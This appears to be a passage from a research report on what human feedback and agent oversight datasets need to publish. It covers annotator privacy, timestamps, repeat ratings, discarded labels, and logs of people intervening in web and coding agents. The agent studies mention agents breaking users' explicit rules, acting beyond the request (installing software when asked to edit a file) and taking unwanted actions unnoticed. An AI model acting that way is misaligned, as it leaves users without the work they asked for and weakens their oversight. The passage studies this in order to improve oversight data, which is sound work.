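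Stereotyping is a more serious worry. If a developer trains a model to answer as a member of some group would, the model may attribute the same typical opinion to everyone in the group. Orlikowski and colleagues see learning from individuals as a way to avoid this. That is a reason to publish backgrounds together with identifiers, so that researchers can show the spread of opinion within each group as well as the average. PRISM also let participants describe their values, ethnicity and religion in their own words. These answers give researchers a fuller picture of each person, but they are harder to analyse and potentially more revealing.

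The hardest objection to answer is the risk to annotators' privacy. The unique combinations of background details that served as identifiers in *Beyond Demographics* could also help someone work out who an annotator is. Over 95 per cent of participants in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* filled in the demographic questionnaire, but people who share such details with a researcher may not be willing to have them made public.

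Leaving out demographic fields doesn't fully protect annotators either. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) predicted individual ratings well using annotators' survey answers instead of demographics, but those answers also predicted race and gender well above chance. The paper suggests looking for survey questions that help predict ratings while revealing less about annotators.

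An anonymous survey like Anthropic's is the safest compromise. Of the 115 red-team workers who answered, none was under 25, three were Asian and one was Hispanic, so readers can see which groups had few or no respondents without learning anything about a particular worker. The survey doesn't show whether younger or Hispanic workers would have attacked the models differently. To find out, Anthropic would have had to recruit more of them and link their survey answers to their worker codes.

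## Timing, errors and discarded labels

Outsiders need to know when each vote took place to check whether an annotator's votes changed as the person got tired or after the developer rewrote the guidelines. Annotator codes alone only show which votes came from the same person. Outsiders also need the rejected labels and failed checks, because developers usually remove these before publishing and leave only the work they considered good.

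### What the time fields allow

Annotation software usually logs times automatically, so most projects could release these four fields without any extra work from annotators.

| Field | What outsiders can check | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Whether votes changed when the instructions, models or workforce did | Several of these may change in the same week |
| Time spent on the item | Whether the annotator could have read both responses | Breaks, or other questions on the same screen |
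| Position in the session | Whether votes drift as the annotator tires | Harder items may come later, unless the project shuffled them |
| Batch | Whether one delivery of labels differs from the rest | A batch may have its own prompts as well as its own annotators |

Time spent is the most obvious way to find rushed votes. The two necklace responses that divided MultiPref's annotators were 356 and 53 words long. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need about 100 seconds to read both. An annotator who votes after ten seconds almost certainly hasn't finished reading, though someone who dislikes long responses might reject one at a glance.

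Dates matter most when a project changes its instructions, as OpenAI did while collecting data for InstructGPT. Suppose the share of votes for short answers rises from 45 to 60 per cent in the week that a project starts instructing annotators to penalize padding. Dates and a log of revisions let an outsider see that the new instructions probably caused the rise. If the dataset leaves these out, the outsider can only pool the votes from both periods and will find a mild preference for short answers that the annotators may never have had.

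### Falling agreement over seven batches

Few preference datasets have precise times for every label, so the clearest demonstration comes from a related task. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes three students labeling the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. Their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The overall figure of 0.76 counts as "excellent" on the scale used in the paper, so a reader with only that number would have missed the decline.

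The timestamps made it possible to test several explanations. The students sped up, from about 20 seconds per label during training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But the largest increase in speed came early, while agreement was still high, and the students spent about as long on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they didn't. Discarding the fastest labels would therefore not have solved the problem.

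Two of the students also began to give the same label in longer runs, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as labelling on autopilot. The evidence for this is weak. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, but labels in random order would produce runs of about 1.6, given the dataset's overall mix of positive, negative and neutral tweets. A few more neutral tweets in the later batches could have had a similar effect.

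The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. They recommend giving annotators a fixed period to label each batch.

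Another explanation is that the students sometimes worked side by side and talked. They labelled 901 tweets within a minute of one another, which would be difficult unless they started together and kept almost the same pace. In that case, the 0.98 agreement would partly reflect conversation, and 0.65 would be a better estimate of independent agreement. The students also completed the earlier batches closest together in time, so the effects of timing and fatigue are hard to separate. Other researchers can investigate both explanations because the release includes the timestamps.

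### Response time as a sign of preference strength

Psychologists have long found that people choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem about equal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a model in which evidence for each option builds up, with some randomness, until it reaches a threshold and the person decides. The model gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley–Terry formula, but it also predicts the average decision time:

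average time = T × tanh(g / 2) / (g / 2), where tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x))

Here g is the gap between the two responses' scores and T is the average time for an evenly matched pair.

| Score gap | Chance of choosing the better response | Decision time, compared with an even match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 48% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 25% |

Votes barely differ between a gap of 4 and a gap of 8. Among a hundred people, about two would dissent at a gap of 4 and probably none at a gap of 8, but the average decision time would fall by half. When gaps are small, changing the gap affects the votes a lot and the decision time only a little.

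Li and colleagues likewise found that response times helped considerably in estimating people's preferences when those preferences were strong, but added little when they were weak. In simulations based on three real datasets, a system that used both response times and choices misidentified a person's favourite option less often than one that used only choices.

This is harder to apply to chatbot responses. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the approach to more complex reward models and tested it on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images. They point out that researchers often treat the time needed to take in a picture as constant, whereas reading time depends on the text. When reading takes a minute or two, the few seconds spent deciding can easily be too hard to detect in the total.

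*ResponseRank* tested response times on real text comparisons from MultiPref. It compared each annotator's times only with that person's other times, because reading speeds differ, and grouped comparisons by length. The times did not help on this data, although in simulations the method had needed only 61 to 83 per cent of the usual amount of data. Ranking comparisons by how strongly the four annotators agreed raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points, while using the annotators' own statements of a slight or clear preference raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

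MultiPref's annotators also had to grade and justify each preference, so the recorded time covers much more than the choice. Researchers who want to use response time should log when the annotator makes the choice separately from when they submit the form. For existing text datasets, individual votes are a better guide to preference strength than response time.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Tired annotators make more random mistakes, which mostly cancel out over many votes. In a framework first posted in July 2026 and revised in September, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators under sustained strain, for example from disturbing material or heavy workloads, may also start to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their choices could all shift in the same direction, and this bias would not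 cancel out.

If annotators cast a fraction f of the votes under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the supportive response by δ, that response's share of the vote rises by f × δ. With 20 per cent of votes under strain and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more votes would measure the 53 per cent more precisely but would not bring it back to 50. This is true even if the votes are independent, because correlation between them affects only the precision.

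A reward model that fits the new 53–47 split would score the supportive response 0.12 higher than the other one, since ln(0.53 / 0.47) is 0.12. Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the effect. Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its starting version. If the strength of that penalty is λ, training to the theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of the supportive response by exp(0.12 / λ), which more than triples them when λ is 0.1. Training rarely reaches that optimum in practice.

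Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the values of f and δ as illustrations, and they offer no direct evidence that strain has changed anyone's preference votes. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, which vendors may or may not assign to the people who cast preference votes. They first predict that annotators' preference for validating responses grows with their total exposure to distressing content. To test this, researchers would need each annotator's work history, which outsiders lack. Even if the preference grew, the cause might be a change in the tasks the annotators received.

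If a release included annotator codes, times and prompts, outsiders could run a weaker test by checking whether a person's votes shift during a session or after a series of prompts about abuse or self-harm. If votes stayed stable after allowing for the topic, the model version and changes in the instructions, the hypothesis would lose support. The usual check, agreement between annotators, would be of little use because annotators who had all shifted in the same direction would still agree.

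### Telling error from disagreement

A label is an error if the annotator would correct it after reading the item carefully and checking the instructions. Misclicks and skipped text cause errors. Two annotators disagree if they label the same item differently and would both stand by their labels. A single label isn't enough to tell an error from a disagreement, but asking the same annotator to label the item again, without warning, often is.

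| Cause | Same person, same item again | Another person, same item |
|---|---|---|
| Misclick or inattention | Answer often changes | Answers often differ |
| Real disagreement | Answer stays the same | Answers differ |
| No settled preference | Answer often changes | Answers often differ |
| Misread instructions | Answer stays the same | Answers differ, unless others misread them too |

Giving the same person an item more than once separates stable disagreement from inconsistent answers, but it doesn't show whether an inconsistent answer came from carelessness or from having no real opinion. It also misses any mistake that a person makes consistently.

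For a choice between two responses, repeats give an estimate of the error rate even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose an annotator has a settled preference on every pair but picks the wrong response with probability e. Two votes on the same pair match if both are right or both are wrong:

share of matching votes = (1 − e)² + e²

If 90 per cent of the repeats match, e is about 5 per cent. The estimate will be too low if annotators remember their earlier answers.

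*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In the paper's example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The paper also recommends 15 to 20 repeats per person, which at those rates requires each person to label roughly 190 to 400 items. The median PRISM participant contributed only 19 comparisons.

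Even 20 repeats are too few to judge one annotator reliably. If 18 of them match, the annotator's true consistency rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. Repeats are more useful for estimating the error rate of a whole dataset.

### Inconsistent scores in PRISM

PRISM had no planned repeat ratings, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated similar prompts. They counted two scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart on PRISM's 100-point scale. By this measure, the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of similar-prompt pairs, which Ghafouri and colleagues describe as routine behaviour.

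That conclusion is much stronger than the data support. The paper also reports that only 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold covers 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9 per cent were inconsistent, so the median almost certainly comes from this larger set.

Pairs in the larger set share a prompt but not a response. PRISM participants saw up to four models' responses to their opening prompt and scored each one. Four responses form six pairs, so the dataset's 8,011 conversations could produce about 48,000 pairs with the same person and the same prompt. Most of the 43,933 pairs are therefore probably competing responses that a participant scored side by side, in a task meant to elicit different scores.

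The smaller set of 136 inconsistent pairs can be narrowed down to true repeats:

| Requirement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Similar prompts, scores at least 15 points apart | 136 |
| Identical prompts | 135 |
| Identical responses as well | 65 |
| Same model as well | 44 |

These 44 pairs are better evidence of instability, since their scores were 35 points apart on average. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's words, and seems not to have read it the first time.

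Some of the 44 may still not be true repeats. One reply agreed to change the subject during a conversation about slavery, and its quality depends on what came before it. A score may also depend on which other responses were on the screen. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the 44 can't show how often people contradict themselves overall, because they selected these cases for being inconsistent.

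A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a clearer result. It has 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, including three pairs of requests that asked for much the same thing in different words. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

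Removing inconsistent annotators can change a dataset's labels. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and simulated panels drawn only from that half reversed the majority verdict on 17 prompts. But this analysis measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied within a topic. Requests on one topic can differ greatly in harm, so a filter based on that measure could remove people who make careful distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody knows yet whether such filtering improves reward models.

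### How many labels in HH-RLHF are wrong

HH-RLHF has one vote per pair and no marked repeats, so nobody can measure its error rate directly. The best starting point is a check by Anthropic, whose researchers agreed with the workers on about 63 per cent of a small sample. If every pair had a right answer and the researchers always found it, 37 per cent of the workers' labels would be wrong. If researchers and workers made independent mistakes equally often, the matching formula above gives an error rate of about 25 per cent for each. If many of the pairs were matters of taste, the true rate could be far lower.

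*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their scores for each response. In about a quarter of the pairs, the response that the annotator had rejected got the higher average score, even though the models had been trained on those same labels.

The similarity to the 25 per cent above is a coincidence, since the two methods measure different things. A reward model learns the most common patterns in the votes, so it will reject an unusual but sincere preference as readily as a misclick. The pairs it rejects are worth rechecking, but deleting them all would also delete minority opinions.

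### The UltraFeedback scoring bug

Labels can also go wrong after the annotator has finished. UltraFeedback, a large dataset from 2023, contains feedback from GPT-4 instead of people. GPT-4 gave each response an overall score, a written critique and separate ratings for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Argilla, a company that makes annotation software, sorted the data by overall score and found very negative critiques of responses that had the top score of 10.

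The critiques showed that the judge had recognized the bad responses and that the overall scores were wrong. Argilla used the average of the separate ratings to choose the preferred responses and released a new version, and the dataset's creators later corrected the overall scores. If the release had contained only "chosen" and "rejected" responses, outsiders would have seen some strange choices and might have blamed GPT-4's judgment. Human data could have the same fault, and written reasons or separate ratings would expose it.

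### Annotators who use AI to answer

A human feedback dataset may also contain answers that people got from a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34 per cent of participants on the recruitment site Prolific said they used them to answer open-ended questions. Both figures are for written answers, so they cast doubt on the explanations that annotators write for their votes but don't show how many annotators let a chatbot choose between two responses. Clicking a button takes less effort than asking a chatbot, but annotators may be tempted to ask one when the responses are long and technical.

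Agreement checks are unlikely to catch annotators who secretly copy a language model's answers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers repeated text-labelling tasks from published research. Language models agreed with the original human coders about as often as those coders agreed with one another, while the crowdworkers agreed with the coders less often. An annotator who copied a model could therefore look more reliable than one who did the work honestly.

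If many annotators used the same chatbot, their votes would also shift towards that model's preferences. A developer would see agreement rise and might conclude that quality had improved. Meanwhile, the reward model would be learning from another AI's judgments labelled as human feedback. Time fields could reveal some cases, such as a polished paragraph submitted ten seconds after the item opens, but not cases where the annotator waited before submitting.

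### Why discarded labels should be released

Exclusions can remove a large part of a dataset. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and language models can tell whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers had to disregard 23 of their 41 crowdworkers, and paying those workers anyway raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Hiring local students would have been cheaper, at $68.75.

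Exclusions can also change a result. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators prefer a new model, and the developer then removes 30 who failed an attention check. If 20 of those 30 preferred the old model, the new model's share rises from 55 to 64 per cent (45 of 70). The developer may have had good reason to remove them, but readers of the final file can't judge the decision or see that the result depends on it.

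Researchers could use the discarded votes to test whether a project's quality check removed only people who clicked at random. Random clicks should split about evenly between the two models, provided the project shuffled the responses' positions. Among 30 discarded votes, a split of 20 to 10 could still be chance, but a split of 28 to 2 would mean that the check had removed people with a clear opinion.

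Outsiders also need to see the test question to interpret a failed check. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted annotation, selected four test questions from examples on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly. Such easy questions are good at catching people who don't read, but passing them is weak evidence of how someone handles a difficult item. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent ratings persist among people who pass attention checks. If the earlier annotators all came from one background, a test question might also exclude people who read it carefully but understood it differently.

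Developers seldom publish enough to settle such doubts. Abdulmumin and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 papers on language datasets, which found that quality assurance is routinely under-reported. If developers released discarded labels in a separate file, with the reason for each and the date they adopted the exclusion rule, outsiders could repeat an analysis with and without the exclusions. The date matters because a developer who chooses the rule after seeing the votes can, even unintentionally, choose one that favours the new model. Only test questions still in use are worth holding back, since future annotators could look up the answers. Developers can publish them once the project ends.

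## Records of people intervening in AI agents' work

Someone supervising an AI agent can let every step pass without intervening, whereas an annotator comparing two responses has to give an answer, even if it is random. An intervention dataset therefore consists mostly of steps at which the person did nothing, and outside researchers have to decide how to interpret those steps.

### What silence can mean

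Suppose an agent booking a hotel picks a room that the guest can't cancel, and the user doesn't stop it. The log looks the same whether the user is happy with the room, is reading email in another window, or finds out only after the agent has paid.

A person steps in only if they have the chance to act, notice the step in time and object to it. The intervention rate is therefore a product of three shares:

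intervention rate = c × n × o

Here c is the share of steps the person could have stopped, n is the share of those they noticed in time, and o is the share of the noticed steps that they objected to. The table shows two hypothetical supervisors with the same rate.

| Supervisor | c | n | o | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches everything, good agent | 100% | 100% | 8% | 8% |
| Often looks away, poor agent | 50% | 40% | 40% | 8% |

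If the steps that the second supervisor missed were objectionable as often as the ones they noticed, 40 in every 100 steps were objectionable, but the log contains only 8 interventions per 100. A developer who treated the absence of an intervention as approval would train the next model on the other 32 as examples of good work.

Interventions can be ambiguous too. People take over from an agent because it made a mistake, because they have changed their minds, or because they can do the next step faster themselves. Only the first is a criticism of the agent. But a correction often contains more information than a vote, since it shows what the person wanted instead.

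In 2017, Saunders, Sastry, Stuhlmueller and Evans published *Trial without Error*, on safe reinforcement learning through human intervention. More recently, researchers have begun to publish records of people intervening in the work of agents that browse the web and write software.

### Fields an intervention record needs

| Field | What outsiders can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The agent's proposed action | What the person prevented |
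| What the person could see | Whether they could have spotted the problem |
| Step and time of the intervention | How long they had, and whether they acted before the damage |
| Who acted next | Whether they corrected the agent or took the task away from it |
| The person's stated reason | Whether the agent had made a mistake |
| Every step without an intervention | How often people let similar actions pass |

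Researchers need the last field to calculate a rate, so a dataset should keep it even though it takes up the most space. The field should include the attempts that people abandoned.

### CowCorpus and its measures

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, paid 20 people to each do 20 web tasks with the help of an agent. Ten of the tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, came from an existing benchmark, and participants made up the other ten. The dataset, CowCorpus, has 400 trajectories, each a record of one task from the first action to the last.

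The agent ran on GPT-4o inside a browser extension called CowPilot, which highlights each proposed action before carrying it out. The user can let the agent continue, pause it or take over. The log contains every action, who took it and when, and a snapshot of the web page, so it covers most of the fields above. Participants explained their reasons afterwards.

People intervened for three kinds of reasons. Some corrected mistakes or stepped in when the agent kept repeating itself. Others had a preference, sometimes one they had not stated. Several realized they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one. A third group helped with things the agent handled badly, such as drop-down menus and CAPTCHAs.

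Huq and colleagues define an intervention event as an unbroken run of steps taken by the person. They then calculate several measures for each user, including these three:

- Frequency is the number of intervention events divided by the total number of steps.
- Intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps.
- The handback rate is the share of events after which the agent takes at least one more step.

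*CowPilot* (2025), the paper that introduced the extension, includes a five-step example. The agent starts the task and opens a list of forums, but can't find the "space" forum. The user opens that forum in step 3 and restarts the agent, which finds the right post and opens its comments. The first row of the table gives the measures for this trajectory, and the other two rows are invented variations.

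| Steps taken by the person | Frequency | Intensity | Handback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 1/5 = 20% | 1/4 = 25% | 1/1 = 100% |
| Steps 3, 4 and 5 | 1/5 = 20% | 3/2 = 150% | 0/1 = 0% |
| Step 5 | 1/5 = 20% | 1/4 = 25% | 0/1 = 0% |

Intervention frequency is the same in every row, although the person did most of the work in the second. The third row shows a weakness in the handback rate. The person made one small correction at the end, but the rate counts this as keeping control because the agent had nothing left to do.

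One of Huq and colleagues' main findings is that their participants fall into four styles. They describe "Takeover" users as people who step in late and tend not to return control. Part of the link between the two comes from the definition. A dataset field recording whether the task was already complete would separate people who finished the job from people who refused to return control.

The paper also uses "intensity" in two senses. The formula divides human steps by agent steps, but the caption to the dataset's statistics describes intensity as a percentage of all actions. In the second row above, the formula gives 150 per cent and the caption's definition gives 60 per cent.

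The published totals don't settle the question either, because the stated total of human steps is nearly three times what the averages per task imply. The agent's total roughly matches its averages. Neither human figure is reliable enough to quote until someone counts the steps in the logs. The project page of Huq and colleagues lists the paper, the trained models and the code, but not the trajectories.

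Even the full logs would omit some of the times when participants did not intervene. Participants could try each task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so the other attempts are missing. Some participants stopped the agent early because they had seen it fail on a previous attempt, which the dataset may not contain.

### Why the silent steps matter for prediction

Huq and colleagues trained two models to predict, before each agent step, whether the user would intervene. They report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over the same models without it. Readers can put this gain in context because the test data also include steps without interventions. Users intervened in 37 of the 251 steps, so a rule that never predicts an intervention would be right on the other 214, or 85%.

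| Predictor | Correct, of 251 | Interventions found, of 37 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts an intervention | 214 | 0 | 0 |
| Best trained model | 214 | 8 | 8 |

The trained model is no more accurate than the rule, but it is more useful because it finds some interventions. Its improvement over the untrained models is large because they wrongly predicted an intervention at most steps. Huq and colleagues recognize that accuracy is a poor guide here and also score the timing of predictions. On that measure, the trained model scored 0.303, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.293 without special training, and the rule scored 0.

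They left out the participants who never intervened, on the grounds that there was nothing to predict. As a result, interventions are more common in the test data than among all 20 participants, and the test can't measure how many false alarms a hands-off user would get.

Huq and colleagues then built a version of the extension that invites the user to step in only when the model predicts they will want to. Sixteen people rated it 36.8 per cent higher on average than the first participants had rated the original. But its logs would be harder to interpret, because users might not have stepped in at the other steps only because the agent didn't ask. A record should therefore show whether the person stepped in unprompted.

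### SWE-chat and developers who opted in

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from programmers doing their own work, whereas CowCorpus participants knew that researchers wanted to see them supervise an agent. The programmers had installed a tool from Entire.io that saves their conversations with coding agents to their project's public repository. The SWE-chat team searches GitHub for these logs and copies them from projects whose licences allow it.

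The second version of SWE-chat, from September 2026, has nearly 18,000 sessions by 589 users in 707 repositories. It includes the agents' actions and shows whether a person or an agent wrote each line of code in each commit (a saved change to the project).

In sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns and pushed back in another 45.7 per cent. A turn is one user message and the agent's work in response. The software logs an interruption when the user stops the agent mid-turn. Pushback is when the user's next message corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that something is broken.

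The low interruption rate is weak evidence that users approved of the agent's actions. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so many users would have had little time to read what the agent was doing and stop it. The much higher pushback rate suggests that people often waited for the agent to finish and then objected.

Records of interruptions should also include the agent's last action. In one session, a user asked for a change to a project's introductory file, but the agent began installing software. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word, so the user's messages alone don't explain the interruption.

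The same field shows that the command an agent uses to end its planning and ask to start work makes up 14.7 per cent of the last actions before an interruption, but only 0.1 per cent of all its actions. Many users evidently read the plan and stopped the agent before it changed any code.

### How a model labelled the pushback

To find pushback in 229,000 user messages, Baumann and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to classify each message as a correction, rejection, failure report or ordinary message, based on the conversation up to that point.

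To test the model's labels, two of the researchers labelled messages by hand. They worked out the rules on 10 messages, then labelled 90 more independently. For 85 of those 90, they agreed on whether the message was pushback. After settling their differences, they compared their labels for all 100 messages with the model's. The model matched them on whether a message was pushback 79 per cent of the time, and on the exact category 67 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 did better, at 83 and 74 per cent, but cost much more to run on such long conversations.

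Given the error rate of 21 per cent, the true rate could be as low as 25 per cent or as high as 67, rather than the measured 45.7, if every mistake went in the same direction. If the model misjudged pushback and ordinary messages equally often, the true rate would be about 43 per cent, since 0.79 × 0.43 + 0.21 × 0.57 is roughly 0.457. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value, and other researchers can relabel the messages because the dataset includes them.

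The category definitions matter as much as the errors. Under the model's instructions, "on second thought, skip the tests" counts as a correction, even though the agent has done nothing wrong. The 45.7 per cent figure therefore measures how often users changed the agent's course, not how often the agent failed.

### Who is missing from SWE-chat

SWE-chat covers people who chose to install a new tool and publish their logs. It contains no private company code. About 16 per cent of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, whose programmers presumably know the tool unusually well.

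The most important gap is the absence of sessions where the user gave up on the agent, which is the strongest objection a user can make. Entire.io's tool attaches logs to commits, so if a programmer throws away everything the agent did, the log never reaches the repository.

Baumann and colleagues report that a language model rated the success of the captured sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. They estimate that this average would fall to 58.6 if abandoned sessions made up 20 per cent of the total and each scored zero.

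### How the results changed between versions

SWE-chat grows as more programmers publish their logs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the first version and quotes its rates of interruption and pushback. The table compares the second version with these rates and with the changes that Baumann and colleagues list in an appendix.

| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
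|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 205 | 707 |
| Sessions that used Claude Code | 85% | 68.8% |
| Agent-written code that survived into commits | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Turns with an interruption | 5% | 4.5% |
| Turns with other pushback | 41% | 45.7% |

The rise in surviving code is large enough to change the conclusion from people discarding most of the agents' work to people keeping most of it. The appendix doesn't explain the rise. The growth of "vibe coding", in which the agent writes almost all the code, may have contributed but can't be the only cause. In the September data, 65.0 per cent of the agent's code survived in vibe-coding sessions and 55.9 per cent in sessions where both sides contributed. No mixture of the two could produce the earlier figure of 44.3 per cent, so something else must have changed too, such as the agents, the programmers or the calculation.

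The increase in pushback is equally hard to interpret. Baumann and colleagues report that the rate stayed fairly stable from January to September, which suggests that users didn't simply become less satisfied. Changes in labelling or session selection could also have raised the figure. Anyone quoting a rate from SWE-chat should say which version it came from.

### AgentLogs and public sessions without opt-in

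*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) avoided the bias of an opt-in sample by collecting logs that GitHub already shows to the public. GitHub runs coding agents on its own servers, nearly always its Copilot agent, and lists their work in an "Agents" tab on each public repository. Richards and colleagues downloaded 635,886 sessions from 40,565 repositories, covering May 2025 to September 2026. The developers had not signed up for a study, and it remains an open question whether posting work publicly amounts to consent.

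A session in AgentLogs is one run of the agent in response to one request, equivalent to a turn in SWE-chat. The number of AgentLogs sessions should therefore be compared with SWE-chat's 229,000 user messages. By this measure AgentLogs is about 2.8 times as large, rather than the 35 times suggested by comparing session counts.

The dataset's main advantage is that it includes runs that ended in an error and runs whose changes nobody accepted. It also has weaknesses as a record of supervision. These agents work in the background, so the developer may not be watching, and researchers can infer even less from a lack of intervention during a run than they can in SWE-chat. GitHub's website displays a shortened log, while the dataset has the full one, so a researcher can see warning signs that the developer could not.

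| Field | CowCorpus | SWE-chat | AgentLogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | Proposed and taken | Taken or interrupted | Taken |
| What the person could see | Snapshot of the page | Conversation, without attached images | Full log, longer than the one on the website |
| Moment of intervention | Step and time | Place in the conversation | Start of the next session |
| Who acted next | Yes | Yes, with authorship of committed code | Later sessions, but no commits |
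| Stated reason | Comments after the task | Next message, if the user gave one | Next request, often without its context |
| Steps without intervention | One attempt per task | Only sessions attached to a commit | All available public sessions |

The missing commits are a serious gap, because a developer who dislikes the agent's code may fix it by hand without telling the agent.

Counts over time can mislead as well. Between 24 November and 8 December 2025, 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions were requests for a code review, which are rare in the rest of the data. Richards and colleagues think that GitHub briefly logged these requests as agent sessions. Without the field that records what started each session, the surge would look like a sudden change in how developers used agents.

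Companies hold much larger records. Richards and colleagues describe a Microsoft study of 13.5 million conversations with coding agents. Microsoft reported only aggregate figures and did not release the logs.

### How the definition changes the rate

Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026) studied 7,581 pull requests by the Copilot agent in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*. A pull request is a proposed change that the project's developers can discuss, accept ("merge") or close. Each pull request in the sample came from a repository with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) and addressed a task that a developer had assigned to the agent through a written issue.

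Sohail and colleagues count a comment as an intervention only if it addresses the agent as "@copilot". They use this definition because they want to study the work that interventions cause, and the agent has ignored all other comments since August 2025. By this definition, 42 per cent of the pull requests had an intervention.

The other 58 per cent include some clear objections. In one case, the agent edited 14 files, and the developer closed the pull request without comment, then solved the problem separately by editing two. Of the merged pull requests without a comment to the agent, 38 per cent had extra commits by the developer and another 16 per cent had comments that didn't address the agent. Readers can use these figures to recalculate the rate under wider definitions, each of which includes the narrower ones.

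| What counts as an intervention | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A comment addressed to the agent | 3,205 | 42% |
| Also a developer's own commits to a merged pull request | About 4,240 | 56% |
| Also any other comment on a merged pull request | About 4,680 | 62% |
| Also closing a pull request without merging it | About 6,330 | 83% |

The narrowest definition misses fixes that developers made themselves, and the widest includes pull requests they closed for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a software package becoming obsolete. Sohail and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier study by Khelifi, Ouni and Khemaja, which counted any comment, review or commit by a person. Two studies of the same pull requests could therefore report very different intervention rates without error.

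The definition also affects how effective interventions appear. Developers merged 78 per cent of the pull requests with a comment to the agent, compared with 62 per cent of the rest. The second figure is lower partly because developers have little reason to comment on a change they think is hopeless before closing it, so the gap doesn't show that guiding the agent leads to better work.

Tang and colleagues, using some of the same data as SWE-chat, looked for breakdowns between programmers and agents that were visible in the programmers' messages. They used GPT-5.4 to pick out possible episodes with supporting quotations, then to check them again, which ruled out almost half. In command-line sessions, about 70 per cent of which came from SWE-chat's first version, they found roughly 5 episodes per 100 user messages, whereas SWE-chat had labelled 41 per cent of turns as pushback. Most of this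 gap probably comes from the definitions, since one episode can cover several complaints, and a user who merely has a new idea isn't reporting a breakdown.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see silent corrections, which they expect to be more common for some faults than for others. Programmers tend to complain when an agent breaks an explicit rule, but may fix a small coding error in their editor without mentioning it. Broken rules were the most common fault in the study, at 38 per cent of episodes, but part of that lead may reflect which faults programmers choose to mention.

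In 91 per cent of the episodes, the conversation after the complaint doesn't show whether anyone solved the problem. The programmer may have been satisfied and moved on, fixed the code by hand or given up. SWE-chat's record of who wrote each committed line could help with some of these cases, because it shows whether the agent's second attempt ended up in the committed code.

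## Retraining and auditing a reward model

Developers collect preference data mainly to train reward models, so a release is most useful if outsiders can train one from it and get a similar result. Outsiders can then audit that model, or the developer's own if its weights are public, for faults that don't show up in an overall accuracy score.

### The reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work

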